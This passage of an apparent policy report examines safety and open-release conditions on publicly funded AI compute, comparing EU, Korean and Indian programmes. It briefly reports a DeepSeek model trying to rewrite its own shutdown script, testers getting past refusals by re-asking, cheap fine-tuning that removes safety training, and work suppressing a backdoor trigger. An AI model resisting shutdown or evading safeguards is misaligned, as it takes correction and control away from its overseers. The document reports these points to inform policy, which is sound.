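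That may still be good research. A start-up could reasonably decide that a more efficient design was worth more than one large model, and publishing the small model and an account of the design arguably met the release term. But the competition was for large models, and the versions Dragon LLM promised, with 3 and 7 billion parameters and more training data, would also have been too small. The Commission did not object in public. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* called Dragon a milestone and described larger versions as "forthcoming".

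Dragon LLM also released two finance models with 8 billion parameters in November 2025. According to its *Announcing the LLM Open Finance models* (2025), it built them under France 2030, a national investment programme. They therefore do not count towards the EU's return on the compute it gave.

Textgain, a company with 12 employees, refused to release its model almost as soon as it had won. The model, CaLICO, was meant to analyse hate speech, which most chatbots refuse to process. Textgain's chief executive, Guy De Pauw, said in The Brussels Times' *The Belgian company building the world's first AI model* that the company would not make CaLICO open-source because "bad actors" would use it to produce hate speech at scale. He also expected the finished model to be worth several million euros. Both the risk of misuse and the model's value were reasons to keep it closed, so an outsider cannot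 tell how much each one mattered.

De Pauw said that Textgain had failed to find investors for CaLICO, and estimated that its 2 million hours of compute would have cost about €1 million. The compute was therefore worth about four times the cash prize, and Textgain could not have paid for it. The argument that winners owed the public something in return was strongest for Textgain, but De Pauw's refusal broke no rule as long as the company published its findings.

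Textgain has since posted two 7-billion-parameter models on Hugging Face, last updated in December 2025, which it describes as "artifacts" for CaLICO. Their names suggest that Textgain started from OLMo 2, an existing open model, although the rules required training from scratch. They look like intermediate versions and had 20 downloads in total.

Unbabel, a translation company, had the strongest record of openness among the winners. André Martins, an Unbabel researcher and a professor in Lisbon, listed the company's projects at a EuroHPC conference in March 2025. In his slides, *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (Martins, 2025), he attributed the prize's computing time to a model called TowerMoE, which he marked as "coming soon". The model does not appear to have been released. Martins also recommended that EuroHPC "encourage / require open science", including open models, data and code.

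Unbabel did publish other models. Slator's *From AI Translation to AI Localization With Unbabel's Open-Weight Tower+* reports that Unbabel released three open-weight translation models in June 2025, the largest with 72 billion parameters. But Unbabel built these by fine-tuning other developers' models, so they could not have met the competition's rule that models be trained from scratch.

Multiverse Computing specialises in making language models smaller and cheaper to run. In June 2024 it announced that it would use its 800,000 hours to train a model from scratch with methods inspired by quantum physics (Multiverse Computing, 2024). There is no sign of a public release that fits this description. By the arithmetic above, its allocation could have trained the minimum model about three times, though an experimental method may need more compute.

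### When a winner is sold

Buyers have acquired or agreed to acquire two of the five companies. TransPerfect, an American translation company, bought Unbabel in August 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *TransPerfect acquires Unbabel to lead in language AI solutions*. TransPerfect listed "proprietary large language models" among its purchases. In March 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud (2026) signed an agreement to buy Dragon LLM. OVHcloud cited the EU prize as a mark of quality but did not mention any duty to release models.

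The sales don't explain the missing models well, because the releases were due before either sale. The winners had 12 months from June 2024, so their deadline was about the middle of 2025. Tilde was also a few months late, and Dragon LLM was still presenting its first model in October, so perhaps the machines or the paperwork delayed everyone. A sale doesn't normally cancel a company's contracts. If Unbabel had a binding duty to release TowerMoE, that duty probably still applies, but the new owner has less reason to care what the Commission thinks.

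OVHcloud has at least not withdrawn anything. Dragon LLM's Hugging Face account is now called OVHai LLM, and its eight datasets and 3.6-billion-parameter model are still public. The model had 31 downloads in a month. A sale poses a greater risk to models that the company has trained but not yet published, unless the funder or a third party already holds the weights.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

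The Commission's second competition, launched in February 2026, corrected some of these faults. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The Commission expected "open models" that would be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This expectation matches the condition for free computing time in the regulation on AI gigafactories, which had taken effect a few weeks earlier.

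Cineca, the Italian centre that operates Leonardo, published more of the terms in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). The model must show "full alignment" with the AI Act and with open science principles, including open weights and architecture. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, applicants also had to commit to broad community access. None of these announcements allows a paper in place of the model or limits the release to non-commercial use.

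The Commission's announcements don't include a licence or a release date. Releasing "open weights and architecture" would not require the winner to share its training data or code, so a release like Mixtral, which failed the Open Source Initiative's test, might be enough. But when the Commission announced the result in June, it promised an "open-source" model, which should mean sharing more.

What the AI Act clause adds depends on how the winner builds the model. JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, so 2.5% of it for a year is about 5 million GPU-hours, or 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 400 trillion operations a second per chip. EuroHPC's other machines would add somewhat to that. A conventional model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the winner is likely to get. The organisers therefore suggested a mixture-of-experts design,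 which uses only a small part of the model for each token. If a tenth of the parameters were active for each token, training would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between those two figures. A mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters could meet the competition's size requirement and stay below the threshold. The clause on the Act would then cover only the lighter duties that apply to general-purpose models. Whether or not a model crosses the threshold, the clause would add no new duties, only a second penalty for breaching existing ones, as other terms that restate the law do.

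In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium's model will cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". Domyn's earlier models include Domyn-Large, with 263 billion parameters, and Colosseum-355B, both designed for regulated industries such as finance and defence, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Domyn has also published a model with 10 billion parameters under a permissive licence.

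The entry rules left the Commission little choice. A private company under EU control had to lead the project, and applicants had to show experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. None of the companies that won in 2024 had published a model close to that size, and few European companies apart from France's Mistral could have qualified. Requiring this experience was sensible, since most of the 2024 winners fell short of 30 billion parameters. But it also means that the EU's money for open models now goes to a company that was already well established, which is the result Shearer and Davies feared from public compute.

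Domyn's partnership with Nvidia, the American company that distributes its earlier models, is also slightly at odds with the Commission's talk of a sovereign European model. But any winner would have depended on Nvidia, because it makes most of the chips in EuroHPC's AI machines.

In 2024 the Commission divided the compute among several companies, and one delivered in full. This time it has given all the compute to a single project, EUROPA, so it could end up with nothing if that project fails. EUROPA was less than halfway through its year by December 2026, so it is too early to judge.

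### South Korea's knockout

South Korea has tied its support to repeated reviews. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants to build national foundation models, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research led the teams. The programme offered chips, data and help with recruiting, and the teams agreed to publish their models. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months and drop the weakest, gradually concentrating support on those that remained.

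All five Korean teams had put their weights online by the first review, in January 2026. The models included Upstage's Solar Open 100B, SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters, and LG's K-EXAONE, with 236 billion. A far larger share of teams delivered than in the EU, and the timing of the reviews is a likely reason. A Korean team that kept its model private would have had to explain itself within months, while it still wanted more chips, whereas the EU's winners didn't have to release anything until they had used their computing hours.

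Openness also helped outsiders check whether the models were original. In early January the head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived Solar Open from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared some of the two models' published parameters and found them suspiciously similar. Upstage showed its training records and intermediate checkpoints to outside experts at a public session, and he apologised. The parameters he had compared turned out to be often similar even in unrelated models.

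The ministry then eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the originality requirement, because the part of its model that processes images used ready-made weights from Alibaba's Qwen, although using and adapting open components is normal practice in AI. The ministry eliminated NC AI based on its overall score. In February it gave a vacant place to another start-up, Motif Technologies.

A rule against borrowed weights makes a digital commons less useful to the people who contribute to it. Naver Cloud lost its place in the programme for reusing another developer's weights, which is what the programme hoped other companies would do with Korean models. The ministry had a reason for the rule, since a country that wants to be able to build its own models learns less from adapting someone else's. But building that ability is a different aim from enlarging the commons, and a funder that wants both has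 to decide which components a recipient may reuse.

### India's subsidised chips

India has relied less on fixed release terms. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, subsidises chips and also selects some developers to build national models, giving them much more computing power. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first, and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Running continuously, those chips would have provided almost 18 million GPU-hours, more than double what the EU divided among its four main winners.

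Officials discussed taking equity in return for part of this support. It is less clear whether Sarvam was strictly required to publish its models, but it released the weights of two models in March 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It had trained both from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and had presented them at a summit in Delhi in February.

Sarvam had already published a model, Sarvam-M, in May 2025, and was criticised for building it on top of a Mistral model. Sarvam-M does not count as a result of the national project, but it shows that Sarvam was willing to publish weights before it had finished the government-funded models. Other developers joined the programme later, including Soket AI, Gnani AI and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. BharatGen presented a 17-billion-parameter model at the same summit.

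### Promise and delivery

| Recipient | Public support | What it was meant to publish | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | 2 million GPU-hours, €250,000 | A model of at least 30 billion parameters, or findings | 30-billion-parameter model under CC-BY-4.0, and a paper |
| Lingua Custodia (Dragon LLM) | The same | The same | 3.6-billion-parameter model; larger versions promised |
| Textgain | The same | The same | Two 7-billion-parameter intermediate files |
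| Unbabel | The same | The same | No sign of the planned TowerMoE; other open-weight models |
| Multiverse Computing | 800,000 GPU-hours | The same | No sign of the planned model |
| EUROPA (Domyn) | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | An open model of at least 400 billion parameters | Too early to judge |
| South Korea's first five teams | Chips, data and recruitment help, subject to reviews | Open models, largely original | Weights from all five by January 2026 |
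| Sarvam AI | 4,096 H100 chips for six months | Firm duty unclear | 30- and 105-billion-parameter models under Apache 2.0 in March 2026 |

The right-hand column cannot show how much the release terms achieved, because some of these companies would have published their models anyway. Whether they would have built the models without public compute is a separate question. Tilde probably would not have, since few small translation companies could pay for 2 million GPU-hours. It is much harder to tell whether Tilde would have kept its model private without the condition, but it chose a more generous licence than it had to, which suggests it had its own reasons for wanting people to use the model.

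The closest comparison available is EuroLLM-22B, a model with about 22 billion parameters that former Unbabel researchers trained with universities and other companies. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), they released the model with its web data, instruction data and code, which is more than any winner of the first competition is known to have shared. They thanked EuroHPC for three other grants and did not mention the prize. So an overlapping group of people published a large model that wasn't subject to this particular condition, but apparently did not publish the one that was.

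That comparison is flawed because EuroHPC's ordinary research grants are for open science, so EuroLLM's developers also had a duty to share. Many of them also work at universities, where an open release helps a career. Their duty to share and their careers may matter more than the terms of a prize, but one team's choices are too little evidence to separate the effect of the terms from that of who was involved.

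The Korean and Indian results have the same problem, because the companies might have released their models anyway. LG, Naver, Upstage, SK Telecom and Sarvam had all published weights for earlier models. Governments also choose recipients partly for their plans, and companies that dislike openness are less likely to apply, so every recipient could release its model without the programme having influenced any of them.

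The failures are easier to interpret. The EU's first competition obtained one full-size open model, Tilde's TildeOpen, from five companies. Its terms can therefore account for at most one such model, even if Tilde published it only because of the release term.

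## Can one scheme require both safety and open release?

A funder can impose a safety condition and a commons condition on the same project without trouble for most of its life. Risk assessments, tests and secure storage come before release, and none of them stops the developer from publishing the weights afterwards. The two conditions clash in two situations:

- A test shows that a model is dangerous after its developer has promised to publish the weights.
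- The developer has published the weights, but the safety condition still obliges it to monitor use, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

If a model fails a safety test, the developer must break either its promise of safety or its promise of open release. The winner of the EU's competition for an open 400-billion-parameter model could face this choice, because the organisers asked for both open weights and full alignment with the AI Act. If the failure is found after publication, the developer cannot keep the safety promise, because it no longer controls the model.

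### What a developer gives up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can find someone who saved one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate despite its removal.

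A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and fix a flaw for everyone at once. It can't do any of this for copies that others run from released weights. Safety training remains in the weights, but users can cheaply undo it by fine-tuning, and sometimes they don't need to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, and that testers responded by asking again.

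Filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, according to Bengio and colleagues, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A funder could require filtering without restricting release, and would have to do so before training, when it has the most leverage. Filtering would not help with a model for designing drugs or finding software flaws, because such a model needs the same knowledge that makes it dangerous.

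### How much risk does one more model add?

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. Even a dangerous model adds little if people can already download an equivalent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a case from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. But open models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well, so the release probably added little risk. The absolute risk could still be high, since the best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts.

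The strongest open models are slightly behind the closed ones at hacking. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the result covers only hacking, not biology or other fields. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained well behind the leading American models.

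Good measurements of marginal risk are scarce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much extra risk open models will pose. Transformer knew of few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, apart from some reported cyberattacks. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring about past models, but some misuse would go unseen because nobody can monitor private copies.

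Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases also add up. If each of ten successive releases raised some risk by 3%, the total increase would be 34%, even though each release looked harmless compared with the one before. A funder can limit this by comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as the open models available when the programme began.

Most general-purpose language models trained on public compute would pass such a comparison easily, because typical allocations are too small to train anything better than the models people can already download. The difficult cases are specialised models that are the best in their field, and the few projects large enough to come close to the most capable general-purpose models.

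### The case for open weights

Openness can make AI safer. AISI says that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, needs access to the weights. Outsiders with the weights can also study a model without its host's filters. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Someone who could only use the filtered service would have underestimated how often the model does this without safeguards.

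A funder's refusal to publish may also achieve very little. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. No British or European condition could have stopped it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open models because most of the capable ones are now Chinese. This seems right for businesses and researchers, who have no reason to want a badly secured model. Safer American models would do less about criminals, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

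The broadest objection is that restricting open release concentrates power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries have regions that offer GPUs. People elsewhere can adapt a small open model on local machines, but otherwise they have to send their data to a foreign provider. Gomes predicts that restriction without a supervised alternative will push users towards unofficial tools and less accountable suppliers.

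Part of Gomes's evidence is about smuggled chips and employees using banned chatbots, and these cases are rather different from that of a research group that cannot download one publicly funded model. But the argument still counts against a condition that closes a model without offering an alternative. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more people under oversight, and a public compute programme is well placed to provide such a service.

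### What the public could get instead

| Arrangement | What the public receives | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open release below a capability threshold | Full weights of most models | Tests miss an ability, or someone adds it later |
| Hosted service | Use of the model, but no copy | Users evade the filters, or thieves take the weights |
| Downloads for vetted researchers | Independent research on the full model | One leaked copy amounts to an open release |
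| Data, tools and safety results | Materials for other projects | Someone uses them to rebuild the model |
| Small companion model | A weaker model to study and adapt | It inherits dangerous abilities, or misleads researchers about the large one |

A scheme can combine these arrangements. A threshold determines which models the developer may publish, and the other arrangements could replace open release for the rest.

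### Setting the threshold

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, but found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also doubt that licences can prevent misuse, because Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited.

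DeepSeek set out a detailed rule on 3 December 2026. It assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each area there are three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to unacceptable risk, reduce the risks, test it without filters and get approval from an ethics committee.
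- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin.

ChinaTechNews adds that the company approves hosted use and downloads separately. A public funder could usefully copy that rule and the test without filters.

A public scheme should not copy the rest of DeepSeek's policy unchanged. The committee consists of staff from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and outside experts join when necessary (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). The levels also change with the market, so each L2 release makes it easier for the next model to count as L1. DeepSeek may not stand by the policy either. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported that it had disappeared from the company's website a day after publication (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

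Testing a model without filters is still not enough if users can improve it, because, as Toh and Jain point out, a result for the original model is weak evidence about modified copies. Evaluators should therefore try to make the model more dangerous before they approve it. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach its high-capability threshold. Evaluators cannot anticipate every modification, but they can try the obvious, inexpensive ones.

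### Hosting the model

The main substitute for downloading a model is structured access, which lets researchers use the model without receiving its weights. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) proposed a platform of this kind for the US National AI Research Resource. Researchers would spend their allocations on running the models, and could also fine-tune them, compare their outputs and examine their inner workings. Most models would be easy to use, but researchers would have to apply for the riskiest ones and accept limits on what they asked or changed. The operator would watch for suspicious activity.

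Research on an existing model is cheap compared with training one. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of compute. The government could have given every AI doctoral student in the country five times as much for about $9.5 million, the price of training one large model at the time. They also predicted that companies would become less willing to let people download their models. This was only half right, since many of the strongest models are closed but capable open ones are plentiful. The platform is therefore less necessary for general research than they expected, and most useful for the few models that are too dangerous to publish.

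Users of a hosted model can also attack its safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a closed OpenAI model through its fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Unlike with an openly released model, the host can notice the attack and close the account. But a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server cannot use a hosted model to process them, and everyone loses access when the funding ends.

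### Partial releases

The funder could let selected researchers download the model for work that a hosted service cannot support. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access programme. If an independent body chose the researchers, the developer could not turn away its critics. But every download creates another copy to protect, and vetting researchers reveals little about how well they secure their computers. Having them work on the funder's machines would be safer but less convenient.

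A group can publish data, tools and safety results without releasing the finished model. It has to leave out anything that would make the model's dangerous abilities easy to reproduce. For a drug-discovery model, it might release its software and a description of the tests but withhold the toxicity data. Other developers could reuse the published work, but a small company that wanted to run the model would gain very little, and nobody could check the safety results independently.

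A companion model is a small open model that a developer releases to accompany a large closed one. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release such models, but a funder could also make this a condition of funding. The companion would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original, be trained on the same data and on the original's outputs, and be released one to three months later. Before release, the developer would check that the companion didn't expose dangerous abilities.

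The idea depends on whether safety findings transfer from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to change a particular behaviour. Researchers used one to suppress a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then transferred the vector to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Other researchers transferred vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The larger models in these experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas the proposal involves models 20 to 200 times larger. The evidence is promising, but it doesn't establish that a companion could stand in for a frontier model.

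The proposal's estimated cost of $92,759 for an 8-billion-parameter companion also looks low. The estimate includes 5,700 GPU-hours of basic training, enough for about 170 billion tokens at 400 trillion operations a second per GPU. If the original was trained on 10 trillion tokens, training the companion on all of them would take about 330,000 GPU-hours. A developer could use a sample of the data, but the companion would resemble the original less closely.

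### A failed test

Suppose the university group from the tiering example uses its 2 million GPU-hours to train a 15-billion-parameter model that finds software flaws. The group has promised to publish the weights. Before release, an evaluator removes the model's filters, fine-tunes it for attacks and gives it 70 hacking tasks. The model solves 42, compared with 28 for the strongest open model at the start of the project.

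If the contract contained only the promise of open weights, the group could publish the model that afternoon and be in full compliance. The funder might persuade it to wait, but could not reverse a release. The two sides therefore need to have agreed the following terms before training began:

| Question | Term in the contract | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the promise conditional? | The group publishes the weights only after written approval | The weights stay private |
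| What counts as failure? | Solving at least 10 percentage points more tasks than the reference model | The model fails by a clear margin, at 20 points |
| Who tests it? | A government institute or an evaluator the funder chooses | The evaluator reports to both sides |
| Who decides? | An independent panel, within 30 days, after hearing the group | The panel refuses open release |
| What replaces the weights? | Hosted access, plus tools and results the panel has cleared | Approved software maintainers use the model to repair flaws |
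| How long does this last? | The panel reviews the decision every six months | The group can apply again |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the pass mark shouldn't depend on small differences in score. With 70 tasks, a gap of five percentage points is only three or four tasks, which could easily be luck. The panel should also be able to order a repeat test or refuse a model that passed narrowly but did something alarming.

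Hosting this model would be cheap because it fits on one good GPU, which costs about $17,500 a year at $2 an hour. If the funder had set aside 1% of the allocation's value, or $40,000, that money could have paid for more than two years of light use, excluding staff costs. A companion model would make less sense, because even at 5% of the original's size it would have only 750 million parameters.

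The approval rule also has to cover unfinished copies of the model. If this group published checkpoints during training, as BigScience did with BLOOM, someone else could finish training from the 90% checkpoint with about 200,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000, instead of paying $4 million to train a model from scratch. The group should withhold each checkpoint until the evaluator has tested it.

A company in the group's position might welcome a failed test, since it would then have a closed model to sell. Textgain, for example, had both commercial and safety reasons to keep CaLICO closed. The contract should remove this temptation by requiring a company to repay the value of the compute if it sells access to a model that the panel has withheld. A group that wants to publish, on the other hand, has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities, so neither kind of developer should run the decisive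 test itself.

At the six-month review, the panel should check whether equally capable open models have appeared. If they have, releasing this one would add little risk, and the public could have the weights it paid for. The delay might be fairly short for a model withheld for its hacking ability, because open models have been catching up quickly in that area, but it could be permanent for a model that designs toxins.

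## Would companies accept the conditions, and keep them?

Contract terms for a failed safety test only matter if a developer signs the contract. A company has reason to sign if:

value of the computing > cost of compliance + income lost by sharing

For a company that could rent the same chips, the computing is worth at most the rental price. At $2 an hour, 2 million GPU-hours are worth $4 million. Suppose that tests, security work and paperwork cost $300,000, and that publishing the weights costs a company 60% of what it would have earned from a closed model. It would keep the other 40% by selling hosting, support and customised versions.

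| Applicant | Expected income from a closed model | Income lost by publishing | Net gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | None | None | $3.7 million |
| Start-up with a model for legal documents | $3 million | $1.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Start-up with a model for drug design | $20 million | $12 million | Loss of $8.3 million |
| Large developer | Billions | Billions | Loss of billions |

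These figures are illustrative, apart from the 2 million hours. On these assumptions, a company accepts if it expects to earn less than about $6.2 million from a closed model. The condition therefore filters out the models that their developers think most valuable, and the public gets the rest. The lab would never have spent $4 million on the hours, so it may value them at less than that, but it has so little to lose that it would probably accept anyway.

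A safety condition alone costs the drug-design start-up only $300,000, so it would sign. The cost of testing depends much more on the model's size and field than on its expected sales, while the cost of publishing rises with how much the company hopes to earn.

The result changes if the drug-design start-up can't raise $4 million. It then has to choose between an open model and no model, and it accepts the conditions because keeping 40% of $20 million is much better than nothing. Textgain had similarly failed to find investors before it won the EU's computing hours. Nagar and Eaves note that American start-ups may be able to use strong private financing instead, so identical terms would probably attract more promising companies in Europe than in the United States.

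### What is a GPU-hour worth?

Two dollars an hour is a low price to rent a recent chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. At $2.74, $3.53 and $4.50 an hour, 2 million hours would be worth $5.5 million, $7.1 million and $9 million respectively. The EU's winners used older chips, so their hours were worth less.

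For most of 2026, the market gave companies more reason to accept the conditions. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how GPU rents rose while the price of tokens, which users pay to run a model, plunged. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. These changes made free GPU hours more valuable to start-ups and reduced the value of the closed models they would give up.

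This could reverse quickly. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A company that accepted the conditions when rents were high may find six months later that it could rent computing cheaply without them.

A funder can at least avoid later disputes about what an allocation was worth by tying its value to a published index. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced plans in August for contracts based on hourly rental indexes for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. A funder could use the same indexes to set what a company would owe if it broke its agreement.

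### The largest developers

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The total, up to $740 billion, is for data centres, chips and other infrastructure.

The four main winners of the EU's 2024 competition shared 8 million GPU-hours, worth about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The four big technology companies spend that much every 11 minutes. A full year of Isambard-AI's output, about 48 million GPU-hours, would be worth $96 million at the same rate, or a little over an hour of their spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they might well welcome help, but not in amounts this small.

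In the United States, some of these companies, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, donate cloud credits and other resources to the National AI Research Resource pilot. Nagar and Eaves count 26 corporate and nonprofit partners in the pilot. Conditions on the programme's users don't apply to the donors' own models, and a donor that disliked the terms could stop giving.

Conditions on public compute therefore bind universities and start-ups much more than the companies whose models Whittlestone and colleagues wanted to govern. This objection has three common replies.

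One argument is that smaller developers matter in their own right. This is convincing for safety, because a small specialised model can be dangerous and its developer may not be covered by any other rule. It is also fairly convincing for open sharing, since many users need a model for a neglected language or a scientific task more than they need another general chatbot. Small companies clearly want the computing hours, but the EU competition's release terms were weak, so it is unclear how many applicants would have accepted strict ones.

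Another reply is that norms spread from public programmes to private ones, and biology offers some support for this. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has attached safety guidelines for work with engineered DNA to its grants since the 1970s. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind, including privately funded projects, and some companies that take no NIH money follow them voluntarily. But the NIH guidelines came from the dominant funder of academic biology. Public compute has no comparable position in AI, where the largest companies employ many of the leading researchers and own most of the machines.

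The last reply is that governments control other things that large developers need, such as land, electricity connections and planning permission. Phillips expects regulatory opposition to AI construction to raise companies' costs, and a delayed data centre would hurt Amazon far more than losing 2 million GPU-hours. However, a local council that decides on a building may have neither the power nor the expertise to demand safety tests for models trained inside it. A government that used planning permission this way would also be regulating large developers through their buildings, which needs its own justification. Governments therefore have influence over these companies, but this is not evidence that public compute gives it to them.

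Davies and Vipra recommend conditions on users as one of five measures against value capture. The others include protecting compute policy from industry lobbying, using government purchasing strategically and acting directly against market concentration. When a start-up spends a public voucher with a large cloud company, the money goes to that company, so a government may get more from placing conditions on the cloud company than on the start-up.

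### Lessons from the CHIPS Act

Large, profitable companies accept conditions when the subsidy is big enough. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered billions of dollars to companies that built semiconductor factories in the United States. On penalty of repayment, the law barred recipients from spending the money on share buybacks and limited their expansion in China for ten years. The Commerce Department added terms for awards above $150 million, including requirements to plan for workers' child care and share unexpectedly high profits with the government.

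The chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in 2023 that some of the conditions were unacceptable. The following year TSMC took $6.6 billion anyway, agreeing to share excess profits and to limit buybacks for five years. The award covered about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to invest in Arizona. A government would need about $74 billion to cover the same share of investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 alone.

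Some of the conditions did not last. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a 10% stake in Intel in return for roughly $11 billion in subsidies. Intel announced that, as part of the deal, the government dropped the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid. Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, recalls that Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the law, said the law was never intended to have the government take a major stake in Intel or any other large company.

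Equity has since become a regular condition. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the department signed letters of intent to give seven companies a combined $874 million for research and development in areas such as AI and photonics. GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million, Kepler up to $245 million and Multibeam up to $140 million. *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026) describes giving the government equity as a requirement for receiving the money. Each stake is a minority stake and gives the government no control.

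These companies' willingness to sign is only weak evidence that AI developers would accept open release. A company that sells the government some shares still owns its designs and can keep them secret. Officials also find equity much easier to check than safety tests or a duty to share, because they only have to confirm that they hold the shares.

The Intel deal is more relevant to whether conditions last. A condition protects the public only while the government wants to enforce it, and a new administration may prefer to trade it for something else. This may soon matter for compute directly. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a shift in Washington from subsidising chip factories to supporting a broader range of AI computing.

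### After the last GPU-hour

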